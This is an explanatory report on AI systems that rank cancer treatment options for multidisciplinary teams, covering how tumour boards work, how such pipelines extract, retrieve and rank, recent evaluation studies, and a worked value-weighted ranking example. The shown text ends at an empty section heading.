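# AI systems that rank treatment options: how they work, how they fail and what oversight they need

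## How treatment options are chosen by a team and with a patient

An AI system that ranks treatment options takes in a patient's medical record and returns an ordered list of treatments for clinicians to consider. Most of the evidence on such systems comes from cancer care, where hospitals rarely leave the choice of treatment to one doctor. Specialists from several disciplines meet, usually every week, to discuss each patient and agree a recommendation. British hospitals call this group a multidisciplinary team, or MDT. The usual term for a cancer team in American hospitals and in much of the research is tumour board.

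The system lists candidate treatments that nobody has endorsed yet. The team reviews them, and then a clinician discusses the options with the patient, who may want something the team had not considered. What the AI can add depends on how well this process works without it.

### From the test results to the meeting

In an invented case, a 72-year-old man has a raised blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein that can point to prostate cancer. An MRI scan shows a suspicious area, a biopsy confirms an aggressive cancer, and further scans find no spread to the bones or lymph nodes. Doctors call this high-risk localised disease, which means a cure is still possible but the cancer is more likely than most to spread or come back. He also has mild heart failure and looks after his wife, who has dementia.

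His urologist refers him to the weekly urology meeting, and a coordinator adds him to the list. According to Cancer Research UK's *Expert cancer meetings are under growing pressure* (2017), these meetings typically include cancer consultants, specialist nurses, radiologists (who interpret the scans) and histopathologists (who examine the tissue under a microscope). In urology, the consultants include surgeons who remove prostates and oncologists who treat them with radiation, so specialists in both treatments hear the case together. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Evaluating cancer multidisciplinary team (MDT) meetings* (2026), a survey of 1,455 staff across the UK between May and July 2025, found that a typical meeting has 11 to 20 people, or 21 to 40 for head and neck cancer.

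The team works from the referral form, the scans, the pathology report and whatever the people present remember about the patient. *Multidisciplinary team meetings*, the Royal College of Radiologists' standards for radiologists, also asks for a score of the patient's general condition on a recognised scale. The ECOG scale, for example, runs from 0 (fully active) through 4 (unable to leave a bed or chair) to 5 (dead). The team would learn from a score of 1 that the man cannot manage strenuous activity, but would not learn about his wife.

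### A recommendation, and then a decision

After a few minutes the team might settle on radiotherapy with two to three years of hormone treatment, but ask for a cardiologist's opinion first. Somebody types the decision into the record in a sentence or two.

NHS England's *Transforming MDTM* (2017) describes the decisions of a multidisciplinary team meeting as guidance for the treating clinician, who stays accountable for any intervention. *Proposals for the reshaping of cancer services in England* (2025), a briefing by the Royal College of Radiologists and four other professional bodies, goes further. It says that the meeting can only recommend treatment, and that the treatment decision requires the patient's presence, priorities and perspective.

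The patient is usually absent from the meeting. Many team members prefer this because they expect that his presence would make him more anxious and colleagues less free to discuss the case. Others consider his absence the main flaw. One respondent to the 2026 survey wrote that meetings "miss one major component: the patient or a representative of the patient's interests". Yet when the Royal College of Radiologists asked staff what the meetings do for patients, the most frequent theme was tailoring treatment to individual needs and preferences, with 353 mentions. Both can be true, because the team can learn something of what the patient wants from a specialist nurse who has met him, if she attends and speaks up, but has only the record when she is on leave.

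A week later he sees the oncologist, who explains that radiotherapy means twenty sessions over four weeks at a hospital an hour away. He asks who will sit with his wife. The team's recommendation may still be workable if the hospital can arrange respite care. An AI system that ranked his options before the meeting would have used the same record as the team, which did not mention that his wife needs someone with her.

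### Guidelines and their grades

The team and the oncologist start from clinical guidelines and hospital protocols. To write a guideline, a panel of experts reviews the research on a disease and sets out which treatments suit which patients. Well-known publishers of cancer guidelines include the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of American cancer centres, and the European Society for Medical Oncology. Hospitals then write protocols, which turn this general advice into doses, schedules and checks.

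Guidelines usually grade the quality of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation separately. In GRADE, a scheme that many panels use, evidence from randomised trials starts as high certainty and evidence from observational studies starts as low. The panel then lowers the rating for problems such as bias, small samples or conflicting results, or occasionally raises it. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. The recommendation is either strong or conditional. A strong recommendation means that the panel expects nearly all well-informed patients to want the treatment, while a conditional one means that it expects many to choose differently.

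The NCCN combines the two judgements in one label. Category 1 requires high-level evidence and the support of at least 85% of the panel. Category 2A requires the same support but rests on weaker evidence. Category 2B means that between 50% and 85% of the panel supports the recommendation, and category 3 means that the panel has a major disagreement. Most NCCN recommendations are 2A, so a treatment can be standard practice among experts without support from a large randomised trial.

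These grades show how sure the panel is that a treatment is worth giving. They are easy to mistake for a ranking, but they don't measure how much better one treatment is than the next. Two drugs can both be category 1 because each beat an older drug in its own trial, even if nobody has compared them with each other. Guidelines also offer less for patients whom trials tend to exclude, such as older people with several illnesses, including the man with heart failure.

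The Royal College of Radiologists pointed out in 2025 that England has no nationally agreed protocols for radiotherapy or cancer drugs, so each service writes and updates its own, and they vary significantly. Two hospitals can therefore treat the same patient differently while each follows its own protocol. An AI system built around one hospital's protocol would then appear mistaken at the other.

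### When the best choice depends on the patient

For some conditions, the evidence leaves little doubt about which treatment to choose. For example, almost anyone with bacterial meningitis who wants to live would accept antibiotics. Other decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning the best option depends on how the patient values the different outcomes.

The man's case is one of those. Surgery would remove the prostate in one operation, with a risk of lasting urine leakage and loss of erections, and his heart makes the anaesthetic more dangerous. Radiotherapy with hormone treatment avoids the operation but can irritate the bowel and bladder. The hormone drugs cause fatigue, hot flushes and loss of sexual desire for as long as he takes them, and there is some concern that they also affect the heart. Hormone treatment alone can hold the cancer back for years but does not cure it, and might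 still suit a man who expects his heart to fail first. A better trial could narrow the uncertainty about each of these outcomes, but it could not establish how much leakage he would accept for a better chance of cure.

Clinician and patient should settle such questions together, using the evidence and the patient's own priorities, an approach usually called shared decision-making. The clinician explains that there is a choice, describes the options with their likely benefits and harms, asks what matters to the patient, and reaches a decision with the patient, which may be to have no treatment for now. What the patient should be told about an AI system that helped to produce the options is a separate question.

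### The pressures on the meeting

The first argument for computer help is that teams have little time to discuss each patient. In research published in January 2017, Cancer Research UK followed 624 patient discussions at 24 meetings. The average discussion lasted three minutes, and more than half lasted two minutes or less. About three people spoke in each, and sometimes only one or two, regardless of how many attended. UK teams held 1.4 million such discussions in a year, and the number had grown by 20% annually since 2011.

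Those figures are almost ten years old, but the 2026 survey gives little reason to think the pace has eased. Respondents said a typical breast cancer meeting covers 61 to 80 patients in two to three hours, or one and a half to three minutes each. A urology meeting covers 41 to 60 patients in the same time, or two to four and a half minutes each. Of the staff surveyed, 37% said too little time for discussion was a frequent problem, and one said that having two to four minutes "to prep and then present" leads to errors of omission. The Royal College of Radiologists acknowledged that people with strong views about the meetings may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are rough. The minutes per patient roughly match those observers timed for the research published in 2017.

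Caseload explains part of this. Cancer Research UK's *Improving the effectiveness of multidisciplinary team meetings in cancer services* attributes the growth in the number and complexity of cases to an ageing population and a wider choice of treatments. Thomas reported in *Inside the NHS cancer crisis as senior doctors warn of treatment ‘disaster’* that prostate cancer diagnoses in England, for example, rose from 40,372 in 2013 to 58,137 in 2023. Some specialists also sit on several teams. In the 2026 survey, 22% of staff attended meetings for three or more types of cancer, which could take 6 to 12 hours a week or more, including preparation.

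Missing information is another problem. Of the respondents, 44% complained of insufficient detail on the referral form, 40% of unavailable pathology results and 44% of repeat discussions of the same patients. These complaints are probably connected, since a team that lacks a biopsy result often has to discuss the patient again the following week. Reading the record faster would not help if the laboratory has not yet issued the result.

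Access to expertise is uneven too. In August 2025 the Royal College of Radiologists' *Royal colleges call for reform of ‘inefficient’ cancer treatment decision-making* cited a national audit which found that 30% of patients who, like the man described here, have high-risk prostate cancer get neither surgery nor radiotherapy aimed at a cure. The share ranges from 20% to 43% across services. Some of these men are too frail for treatment or decline it, and some areas have older and sicker populations. The colleges interpret the variation as evidence of unequal access, which is plausible because shortages of doctors also vary by area. Mansfield's *Cancer and scan delays worsening as staff shortages hit Welsh NHS* reported the college's 2026 figures for clinical oncologists in Wales, which show a shortfall of 39% in the north and 11% in the south.

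The professional bodies' remedy is to discuss fewer patients. The 2017 NHS England document already proposed listing patients who need discussion separately from those who go straight onto an agreed pathway, with regular audits of how they fare. But in 2025 only 46% of surveyed staff knew of the streamlining guidance that NHS England issued in 2020, and 13% of those reported full implementation. The college is now reviewing the meetings for the government and has promised new guidance in spring 2027, according to Healthcare Management's *Reform of MDT team working needed to meet National Cancer Plan targets*. If this triage becomes common, the full team might never see an AI system's ranked list for a straightforward patient. The lists it did see would be for complicated patients, for whom guidelines offer the least help.

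### What an AI list is meant to add

Many of the newer systems use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that developers train on enormous amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Training sets the model's many numerical weights, which let it write a fluent paragraph about a drug without consulting any document. It has no information published after its training unless somebody supplies it.

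Grounding is meant to fix that by giving the model the guideline, case or paper on which its answer must rest. The software usually searches a library and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. A clinician can then compare the answer with the passages, which matters because a model can misinterpret text even when it is in the prompt.

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. It might search the record for the latest kidney test, run a risk calculator, look up a guideline and then search again, depending on the results.

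However the system works, its output can take several forms. For the man with prostate cancer, a plain list would contain surgery, radiotherapy with hormone treatment, and hormone treatment alone. It implies that each is worth considering, and it is wrong if it omits a good option or includes a bad one. A ranked list puts the same three in order of preference, with or without scores. This implies much more, because ranking requires a standard for what counts as better, such as survival, side effects or agreement with a guideline, and the patient has not yet said which of these he cares about. Without scores, the reader also cannot tell whether the top two options were nearly tied. A single recommendation shows only the top option, so a doctor who doubts it has to think of the alternatives unaided.

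Clinical use is still tentative. *How AI Is Shaping Decision-Making in Lung Cancer Across Disciplines* (ASCO AI in Oncology, October 2026) reported that no AI tool had approval to determine how a patient with lung cancer should be treated. Of 693 comments about AI from staff in British cancer teams in the 2026 survey, 327 were open to trying it, 281 were uncertain and 85 were hostile. Staff most often suggested using it to help with clinical decisions (123 mentions), followed by administrative support (113), and in 78 comments they asked for basic digital equipment to work first.

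Supporters of ranked lists claim four benefits, all of which need testing. The first is that teams will overlook fewer options. A clinical trial or an uncommon drug can easily go unmentioned when three people discuss a patient for three minutes, whereas software can run through the same catalogue for every patient. A fair test would count both the useful options the software added and the unsuitable ones the team spent time dismissing.

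The second claim is that AI support improves preparation. A review, *Artificial intelligence in multidisciplinary tumor boards enhancing decision making and clinical outcomes* (2025), lists faster synthesis of information and clearer documentation of options among the benefits. This saves time only if checking the summary is quicker than reading the record. The third claim, also made in that review, is that AI brings more consistent alignment with guidelines. Consistency would help where services differ for no good reason, but a system that recommended the standard treatment to every 72-year-old man would be consistent and still wrong for some men with heart failure.

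The fourth benefit is wider access to expertise, which may be the most attractive one for a hospital that cannot recruit an oncologist. It is also the hardest to deliver safely, because the hospitals that stand to gain most from it have the fewest specialists able to recognise a bad list of treatment options.

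## From the patient's record to a list of candidate treatments

A patient's record consists of documents that different people wrote for different purposes. To turn it into a list of treatments, most systems extract the facts, arrange them in a standard form, look up guidelines, earlier cases and research papers, and then write out candidate treatments with reasons. Each step passes on only part of the information it receives, so later steps rarely recover a fact that an early step leaves out.

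HemaGuide, a system for blood cancers, goes through all of these steps. A team from the German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) and Heidelberg University Hospital developed it and published their tests in 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *LLM Agent Shows Concordance With Tumor Board Decisions in Hematologic Malignancies* (2026) describes a four-step workflow. The software extracts the case from routine clinical documents, adds context and classifies the case, selects one of three modes for finding evidence, and combines the evidence into a recommendation with reasons. The output resembles a tumour board's recommendation rather than a ranked list, but a system that ranks treatments needs much the same steps. According to DKFZ's *New AI System Provides Treatment Recommendations for Complex Blood Cancers*, hospitals can run HemaGuide entirely on their own servers, so patient data can stay on site.

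An invented example shows where information can go missing. A 66-year-old woman has cancer of the larynx (the voice box) that has spread to lymph nodes in her neck. One option is radiotherapy with cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug that makes the radiation more effective but can damage the kidneys. Her hospital's protocol allows cisplatin only if her kidneys' filtration rate is at least 60 millilitres a minute. Her GP measured it at 38 last month and attached the result to the referral letter as a scanned page.

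### Extracting the facts

This step extracts the diagnosis, stage, earlier treatments and other illnesses from free text, such as referral letters, clinic notes, and pathology and scan reports. HemaGuide usually starts from a briefing or case summary written for the tumour board. That makes the job easier, but the software can't extract what the writer left out.

Other systems start from the patient's record. In *A Retrospective Evaluation of the Microsoft Healthcare Agent Orchestrator*, researchers at the Mayo Clinic used Microsoft's platform to write tumour board summaries from up to 1,000 of each patient's most recent notes. Trainee oncologists spent about 14 minutes less per patient reviewing these summaries than writing their own, although they may already have known some of the cases. The summaries captured most of the content of the reference summaries, but also included a good deal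 of extra material, which isn't necessarily wrong but takes time to read. The researchers also found that the summaries lacked some information particular specialties needed, and that links did not reliably lead back to the original document. For a patient with decades of illness, the limit of 1,000 notes could exclude something important.

Dates are easy to lose as well. A doctor may write in March about a scan from January, and a later report may correct an earlier one. *TumorBoard* (2026), a design for brain cancer care, stores when each event happened, when somebody documented it, where the information came from, how certain it is and whether a later entry replaces it. The system's agents can add their own conclusions but cannot alter the original evidence, so if an agent misinterprets a scan report, a clinician can still check the original.

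In the woman's case, the software can't read the scanned page. It correctly extracts her diagnosis, stage and high blood pressure but records nothing about her kidneys, so its output is incomplete but so far contains no false statements.

### Putting the case into a standard form

The extracted facts then go into a fixed structure. HemaGuide uses nine clinical sections, with optional layers for genetic findings. A fixed structure makes cases comparable and lets the software search for one aspect of a case at a time. It also leaves out facts that have no obvious heading. Even if somebody had recorded that the man in the previous section looks after his wife, that detail might be lost at this step.

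Documents can also contradict each other, and a form with only one box for the cancer's stage hides the disagreement. *Multi-Agent Intelligence for Multidisciplinary Decision-Making in Gastrointestinal Oncology* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks for this. It has separate agents for clinical notes, endoscopy images, radiology reports and laboratory results, and a fifth agent that combines their findings. If the endoscopy and radiology agents give stages more than one level apart, the software flags the discrepancy and prompts the fifth agent to recommend confirmation by a pathologist. However, the radiology agent works from written reports, so any mistake the radiologist made carries over into its findings.

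Blank fields are harder to handle than contradictions. A blank might mean that a test was normal, that nobody did it, or that the software missed the result. When a language model turns the form into prose, "no kidney result found" can easily become "no known kidney problems". The woman's form has a blank for kidney function, which looks the same as the other blanks.

### Finding guidelines, earlier cases and papers

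Once the form is complete, HemaGuide selects one of three modes to find information to compare it with. Guideline mode uses flowcharts for each disease, which the developers drew from clinical guidelines and standard operating procedures, and suits patients whose situation the flowcharts cover. Advanced mode searches more than 2,000 real tumour board discussions of leukaemias, lymphomas and plasma cell disorders for similar patients, and also runs a targeted search of the research literature. Molecular mode interprets changes in the tumour's DNA and searches for papers on them, to help distinguish harmless changes from those that drive the cancer and may be drug targets.

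The choice of mode limits every later step. A patient whose lymphoma has returned after four treatments may not be covered by any guideline, so guideline mode would return treatments meant for patients in a different situation.

Searches for similar text usually rely on embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage. The software converts the case and every stored passage into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the case, even if the wording differs. But the search can only match what is in the case, and a passage can be close in meaning without being clinically relevant. Two patients with the same cancer and treatment history will look very similar even if one has failing kidneys.

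A memory of past tumour board decisions records what the specialists chose, which may not have worked. If the board preferred one drug out of habit, the memory will pass on that preference. Still, for late-stage patients whom guidelines barely cover, several similar cases may be the most useful evidence available.

Some clinicians already use retrieval alone. In CancerNetwork's *How Is AI Already Being Used in Blood Cancer Tumor Boards?*, Matthew Matasar of Rutgers Cancer Institute described using retrieval tools such as OpenEvidence during live tumour board discussions. The specialists in those discussions do the remaining steps themselves.

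For the woman with laryngeal cancer, the search returns a guideline passage that recommends radiotherapy with cisplatin for fit patients at her stage. The 60-millilitre requirement is in a separate document, the hospital's drug protocol. The search may not return that document, because her form doesn't mention kidneys.

HemaGuide's developers also tested how much each component contributes through an ablation study, in which researchers remove or add parts of a system and measure how the results change. They compared 11 levels, from a plain language model to the full agent that chooses its own mode, and measured each one's concordance, or agreement with what the tumour board had decided. ASCO AI in Oncology reported that the gains depended on the type of case, and that no single component was sufficient for all types. A hospital that installed only the flowcharts, or only the case memory,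 should therefore not expect the results of the full system. Concordance is a useful test of the design, but it doesn't establish that the board's decision was best for the patient.

### Three ways to use a guideline

A developer who wants a model to follow guidelines chooses how much information to give it. An ungrounded model receives only the case. A slightly more careful design also tells the model to follow, say, the NCCN guidelines, but doesn't supply their text, so the model has to reconstruct them from its training and may use an old edition or mix several. A grounded design also supplies the current guideline passages.

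An ungrounded model would probably suggest treating the woman with radiotherapy and cisplatin, which is reasonable for most patients with her cancer. A model with the instruction might suggest the same treatment and add that it is "in line with NCCN guidelines", which would make the answer look better supported but no easier to check. A model with both the guideline and the drug protocol in its prompt would at least have the 60-millilitre requirement as well as the case, which has no kidney result. It could still overlook the missing result, but a clinician reading the protocol passage would know to look for it.

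In most studies that compare them, grounded systems do much better than ungrounded ones. *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, a much older model than those of 2026, on 20 simulated patients with gastrointestinal cancers. Experts had listed 109 statements that good answers should contain. GPT-4 alone supplied 30.3% of them, while GPT-4 with tools and a library of about 6,800 medical documents supplied 87.2%. Not all of the improvement came from the library, because the tools also measured tumours on scans and detected mutations in tissue images, and GPT-4 alone didn't have those findings.

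HemaGuide's developers tested six models, including OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b, on 45 complex cases, both alone and inside the system. Haematologists who did not know which version they were marking judged that HemaGuide's answers agreed better with the tumour board than the models' answers alone. In *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making*, Gemini 2.5, a general model with access to guidelines, agreed with the board more often than MedGemma, a medical model without them. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was not like-for-like, since the models differed in more than their access to guidelines.

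None of these comparisons separately tests the middle design, a model given the instruction but no text, so it is unclear how much the instruction achieves by itself. A hospital should ask a supplier which design it is buying, because "guideline-based" could describe a model with or without the text.

### Writing the candidates and their reasons

The model uses the form and the retrieved passages to produce candidate treatments, each with a reason and usually a source. It can leave out a suitable option or favour certain kinds of treatment. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* compared several families of models with real tumour boards and found that all the models tended to recommend too many next steps and more aggressive treatment. In one case the board had recommended just radiotherapy after surgery. The models suggested another scan first, and then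 possibly a second operation or proton therapy, a more specialised form of radiation. This tendency might push the option of waiting and repeating the scan far down the list, even though some patients would prefer it.

The model's reasons for suggesting a treatment also need checking. It generates them in the same way as the rest of the answer, so a convincing explanation does not prove that the treatment came from that reasoning. A citation may also be real but irrelevant to the claim. Of the 257 references in the answers that Ferber and colleagues checked, 194 supported the statement they were cited for, 59 were irrelevant and 4 were wrong.

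The woman's list contains radiotherapy with cisplatin, surgery to remove the larynx, and radiotherapy alone. Beside the first option is the explanation that guidelines recommend it for fit patients at her stage and that her record contains no reason to avoid it. The citation is accurate, and the statement about her record is true of the version the software has. The mistake comes from a number missing from that version, so a doctor who checked the guideline would find nothing wrong.

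Somebody would probably notice before she received the drug, since hospitals normally check kidney function before giving cisplatin. By then the team might have spent its three minutes on the wrong plan, and the oncologist might have discussed it with her.

An automatic check could prevent this, but only if its designers had planned for missing results. The gastrointestinal system that Zhang and colleagues built checks proposed treatments against laboratory thresholds, but their published algorithm has no separate rule for missing values. A check that removes cisplatin whenever the filtration rate is below 60 will leave it on the list when the rate is missing, because a blank doesn't count as below 60.

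Requiring a result would be safer. Cisplatin goes on the list if a recent filtration rate is 60 or more and comes off if it is lower. If there is no recent result, cisplatin appears only with a note that somebody must check her kidneys first. *TumorBoard* has a place for such notes, since its planning agent lists prerequisites and a monitoring plan with each ranked option. Because of the note, someone would go back to the referral letter and find the scanned page.

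Language models sometimes detect gaps without a rule of this kind. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, researchers ran two small models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, on the cases of 17 patients and showed the output to the team after it had made its decision. In one of the 17 cases, the output mentioned a follow-up examination that nobody had done yet, which led the team to improve its recommendation. This result doesn't show how many gaps the models missed. A fixed rule is more dependable for a requirement that the hospital already knows about.

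### Whether more tools and more agents help

A single model with a library can miss the drug protocol. *Agentic systems for breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Almeida, Borges and colleagues, July 2026) tested two possible fixes, adding web search and splitting the work among several agents. The study used the cases of 72 real patients from a private clinic in Curitiba, Brazil, with 18 at each of the four stages of breast cancer. Medical students working under a physician wrote a structured summary of each case, so the study tested only the later steps of the pipeline, after extraction.

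The researchers compared seven set-ups. The simplest was a model with no tools. Three others added either web search, a search of PubMed (a database of medical research), or PubMed search with the full text of open-access papers. In the fifth, a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialist agents for drug treatment, surgery, radiotherapy and further examinations. The sixth added an agent to fact-check the draft. The seventh, the most autonomous, kept the fact checker and let the coordinator create agents as needed.

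Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 1,147 criteria for marking the answers, based on the case summaries and the clinic's actual decisions, which the models under test could not see. Each criterion was worth between −10 and +10 points. Another model call judged which criteria an answer met, and the answer's score was its total points divided by the maximum positive points available. For example, if a case had three desirable criteria worth 8, 6 and 4 points and an undesirable one worth −5, an answer that met the first two and also made the undesirable recommendation would score (8 + 6 − 5) ÷ 18, or 0.5. The best score in the study, 0.594, therefore doesn't mean that 59% of patients got the right treatment.

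The overall scores in the table below are sums of the study's scores for each part of treatment. For the best run, the sum differs from the published total by only 0.001, so the table uses the published total.

| Set-up | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.405 | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.527 | 0.545 |
| Web search | 0.393 | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.569 | not run |
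| PubMed | 0.362 | 0.501 | 0.548 | 0.564 | not run |
| PubMed and full papers | 0.399 | 0.504 | 0.545 | not run | not run |
| Four specialist agents | 0.469 | 0.465 | 0.519 | not run | not run |
| Four specialist agents, fact checker | 0.405 | 0.486 | 0.584 | not run | not run |
| Agents created as needed, fact checker | 0.431 | 0.513 | 0.581 | 0.577 | 0.594 |

Tools and agents helped some models but not others. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5, web search alone gave most of the improvement. The most elaborate set-up added only about 0.01 more, too little to distinguish from chance given the researchers' uncertainty of 0.025 on the best score. The oldest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse with any of the search tools and better with four specialist agents. Claude's gain of about 0.05 is doubtful because its score without tools includes a zero for further examinations, where every other run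 scored at least 0.064. The zero may be an error in the marking or the table.

The choice of model made at least as much difference as the arrangement of agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash with no tools scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in any set-up. Average scores also varied by cancer stage, from a high of 0.545 for stage I to a low of 0.441 for stage III, where doctors often have to plan drugs, surgery and radiotherapy together. This is discouraging because a team is more likely to want help with a stage III patient.

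The scores depend on one clinic's decisions and on criteria written by one of the models being tested, not by an oncologist. These weaknesses make the absolute scores uncertain, but they seem less likely to explain why the same tool helped one model and harmed another. A fact checker did not guarantee accuracy. An oncologist who reviewed ten answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash in the most autonomous set-up found 75 errors, so the later steps of a pipeline can't be relied on to correct errors from earlier ones.

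Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from multiple agents in gastrointestinal cancer. They compared their five-agent system with a single model built on the same language model, Qwen-3 32B, and given the same cases. Three senior oncologists scored a sample of reports without knowing which system had produced them. The five-agent system averaged 4.60 out of 5 and the single model 3.76. Switching off the check for contradictions reduced the five-agent system's score to 4.35. Removing only the agent for clinical notes reduced it to 3.65, but this also took away the patient's history, so the drop is weak evidence that a separate agent helps.

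The difference between the two studies may come from what the agents received. In Shanghai, each agent received a different kind of raw material, which the developers had trained it to handle. In Curitiba, all the agents started from the same short summary, so there was less work to divide. Dividing the work may help most when the record is long and mixed, but neither study tested that directly.

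### Oxford's TrustedMDT pilot

The University of Oxford is trying a multi-agent system that works more like the weekly meeting. *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) announced in December that the system, TrustedMDT, would run inside Microsoft Teams at Oxford University Hospitals. One agent summarises the record, another works out the stage of the cancer and a third proposes treatment. *An AI Copilot for Cancer Care, from Oxford University* describes the treatment agent as grounded in current NCCN and European Society for Medical Oncology guidelines. TrustedMDT uses the same Microsoft platform that the Mayo Clinic researchers evaluated, so it is worth checking for the gaps and unreliable links they found.

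Oxford University Hospitals' *Evaluation and simulated pilot deployment of “TrustedMDT-Copilot”* lists the pilot as a simulation, which suggests that the system is not yet influencing patients' treatment. *296P The TrustedMDT multi-agent ai copilot for tumour boards* (Soltan, Patel and Sharma, 2025) sets out a protocol for evaluating its performance, safety and feasibility in two phases. According to MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026), a news report based largely on Oxford's announcement, the first phase compares the system's output with experts' decisions on anonymised cases. In the second, clinicians use it in simulated meetings to summarise cases, support the discussion and draft treatment plans. They can correct it as they go and review the reasons for its recommendations.

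No results from either phase appear to have come out between January and early October 2026.

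## How the options are put in order

A busy reader may well take the first treatment on a list for the best one. The list for the woman with laryngeal cancer put radiotherapy and cisplatin first, surgery second and radiotherapy alone third. Even if her kidneys had been healthy, the team would have needed to know what produced that order.

### What a rank can mean

The order may follow a guideline panel's preferences. Some guidelines mark certain treatments as preferred, or advise one treatment only when another is unsuitable, and software can copy that order. A doctor can check the software's order against the guideline, although the panel wrote for a type of patient without knowing the details of the individual case.

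The ranking may instead reflect how similar patients were treated in the past. If 14 of the 20 most similar patients in a hospital's files had surgery, the system ranks surgery first. Such a ranking predicts what the tumour board would choose.

It is hard to establish a treatment's predicted benefit, such as this patient's chance of being alive in five years, because nobody can observe the same patient after both surgery and radiotherapy. Many readers would still assume that a rank expresses this benefit.

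Finally, the system may rank options by their overall benefit across several outcomes, weighting each outcome by how much the patient cares about it. This requires somebody to ask the patient how much each outcome matters to them.

These orders can conflict. For the 72-year-old man with prostate cancer, a guideline might favour radiotherapy with hormone treatment, while a hospital with a strong surgical team might have operated on most men like him. He might prefer whichever treatment keeps him at home with his wife.

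### What a language model's order expresses

If an LLM's prompt contains only the case, the model orders the options using patterns in its training text, which includes guidelines, trial reports, textbooks and case reports. A treatment might come first because guideline panels prefer it, or because people have written more about it, and a reader can't tell which from the model's stated reasons. If the user asked for "the best options" without defining "best", there may be no single standard behind the order.

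Grounding an LLM narrows what its order might reflect. An order that follows a supplied guideline passage reflects guideline preference, and one that follows a memory of earlier cases, such as HemaGuide's, leans towards past decisions. A system that uses both may mix them in proportions that nobody has measured. An LLM's order reflects predicted benefit only if somebody has supplied sound outcome estimates and made the model sort by them.

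HCC-STAR, an LLM for liver cancer, has an unusually well-documented ranking method. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model gives each treatment a suitability score between 0 and 1 and lists the highest first. The model learned to match scores supplied by experts who followed guidelines. The ranking therefore reflects which treatments the guidelines favor, as those experts interpreted them, even though the system also estimates survival.

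During training, the model received a reward for good rankings. The published formula adds 1/log₂(i + 1) for each guideline-supported treatment, where i is its position in the list, then divides the total by the highest possible total. If the guideline supports all three treatments on a list, the sum is 1 + 0.63 + 0.5, or 2.13, in any order. The reward therefore trains the model to place suitable treatments above unsuitable ones but not to order the suitable ones. The researchers also describe comparing the model's scores with the experts' scores, so their software may have used a stricter version. Their test of the finished model was stricter than the published formula, giving only half credit for a treatment one place from its correct position.

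In one of their cases, a 44-year-old man with one small tumour, HCC-STAR ranked surgery first, ablation (destroying the tumour in place) second and a liver transplant third. It gave surgery and ablation the same grades for evidence and strength of recommendation, and described survival after surgery as comparable or slightly better. It put the transplant last partly because donor livers are scarce and other patients need them. A doctor who saw only the order would not know that surgery and ablation were close, or that the transplant's place was partly a rationing decision.

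In another case, the researchers replaced the Milan criteria for transplant eligibility with the UCSF criteria. Transplantation went from low to high priority, although nothing about the patient had changed. The researchers present this as an advantage because a hospital could update its rules without retraining the model. It would be an advantage if the list also showed which rules were in force.

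### A formula for value-weighted ranking

A system that ranks by the patient's values needs to know what each treatment is likely to do and how much each outcome matters. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum:

score(a, x) = Σₖ wₖ × E[Yₖ | do(a), x]

Here, a is a treatment, x is what the team knows about the patient, and Yₖ is outcome k, such as survival or natural speech, on a scale where higher is better. The weight wₖ is how much the patient cares about that outcome, and the weights add up to 1. E is the expected (average) outcome. The notation do(a) means that clinicians give treatment a to patients like this one, whatever they would otherwise have chosen. The software calculates a score for each treatment and puts the highest-scoring treatment first.

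A system without the patient's weights still uses some set of weights. If it ranks by survival alone, it gives survival a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. Weighting everything equally is also a choice, and few patients would make it.

### Surgery or chemoradiation for cancer of the larynx

Another invented patient with laryngeal cancer has healthy kidneys. Surgery gives her a 70% chance of surviving five years. Her chance of natural speech after surgery is 10%, because the surgeon will probably have to remove all of her larynx rather than part of it. Chemoradiation, which is radiotherapy with a drug such as cisplatin, gives her a 65% chance of surviving five years and a 75% chance of natural speech. Let w be her weight on survival and 1 − w her weight on speech.

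| Weight on survival (w) | Score for surgery | Score for chemoradiation | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Chemoradiation |
| 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.66 | Chemoradiation |
| 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.655 | Surgery |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Surgery |

Surgery ranks first when 0.70w + 0.10(1 − w) is greater than 0.65w + 0.75(1 − w). This simplifies to 0.05w > 0.65(1 − w), so w must exceed 0.65 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.93. She would have to count one percentage point of survival as worth more than 13 points of natural speech. Some patients would, but a system that ranked by survival would put surgery first for every patient, including those who would hate the result.

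The sum is a simplification because it treats the value of speech as independent of survival, whereas she might care about her voice only if she lives to use it. Still, it makes the trade-off visible, so she or her doctor can object to a number they think is wrong.

The survival figures are also estimates. Suppose the 5-point difference has a standard error of 4 points, meaning that chance would typically move the estimate by about that much. The difference is then 1.25 standard errors above zero. Assuming a normal distribution and no prior information about which treatment is better, there is roughly an 11% chance that chemoradiation gives better survival. That chance would be higher if earlier trials had found little difference.

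This 11% applies to a patient who cares only about survival. If survival has a weight of 0.95, surgery leads by only 1.5 points on the combined score, with a standard error of 3.8. The chance that the order is wrong then rises to about 35%, even if the speech figures are exact. The screen would show surgery first in both cases.

### Why hospital records can give the wrong order

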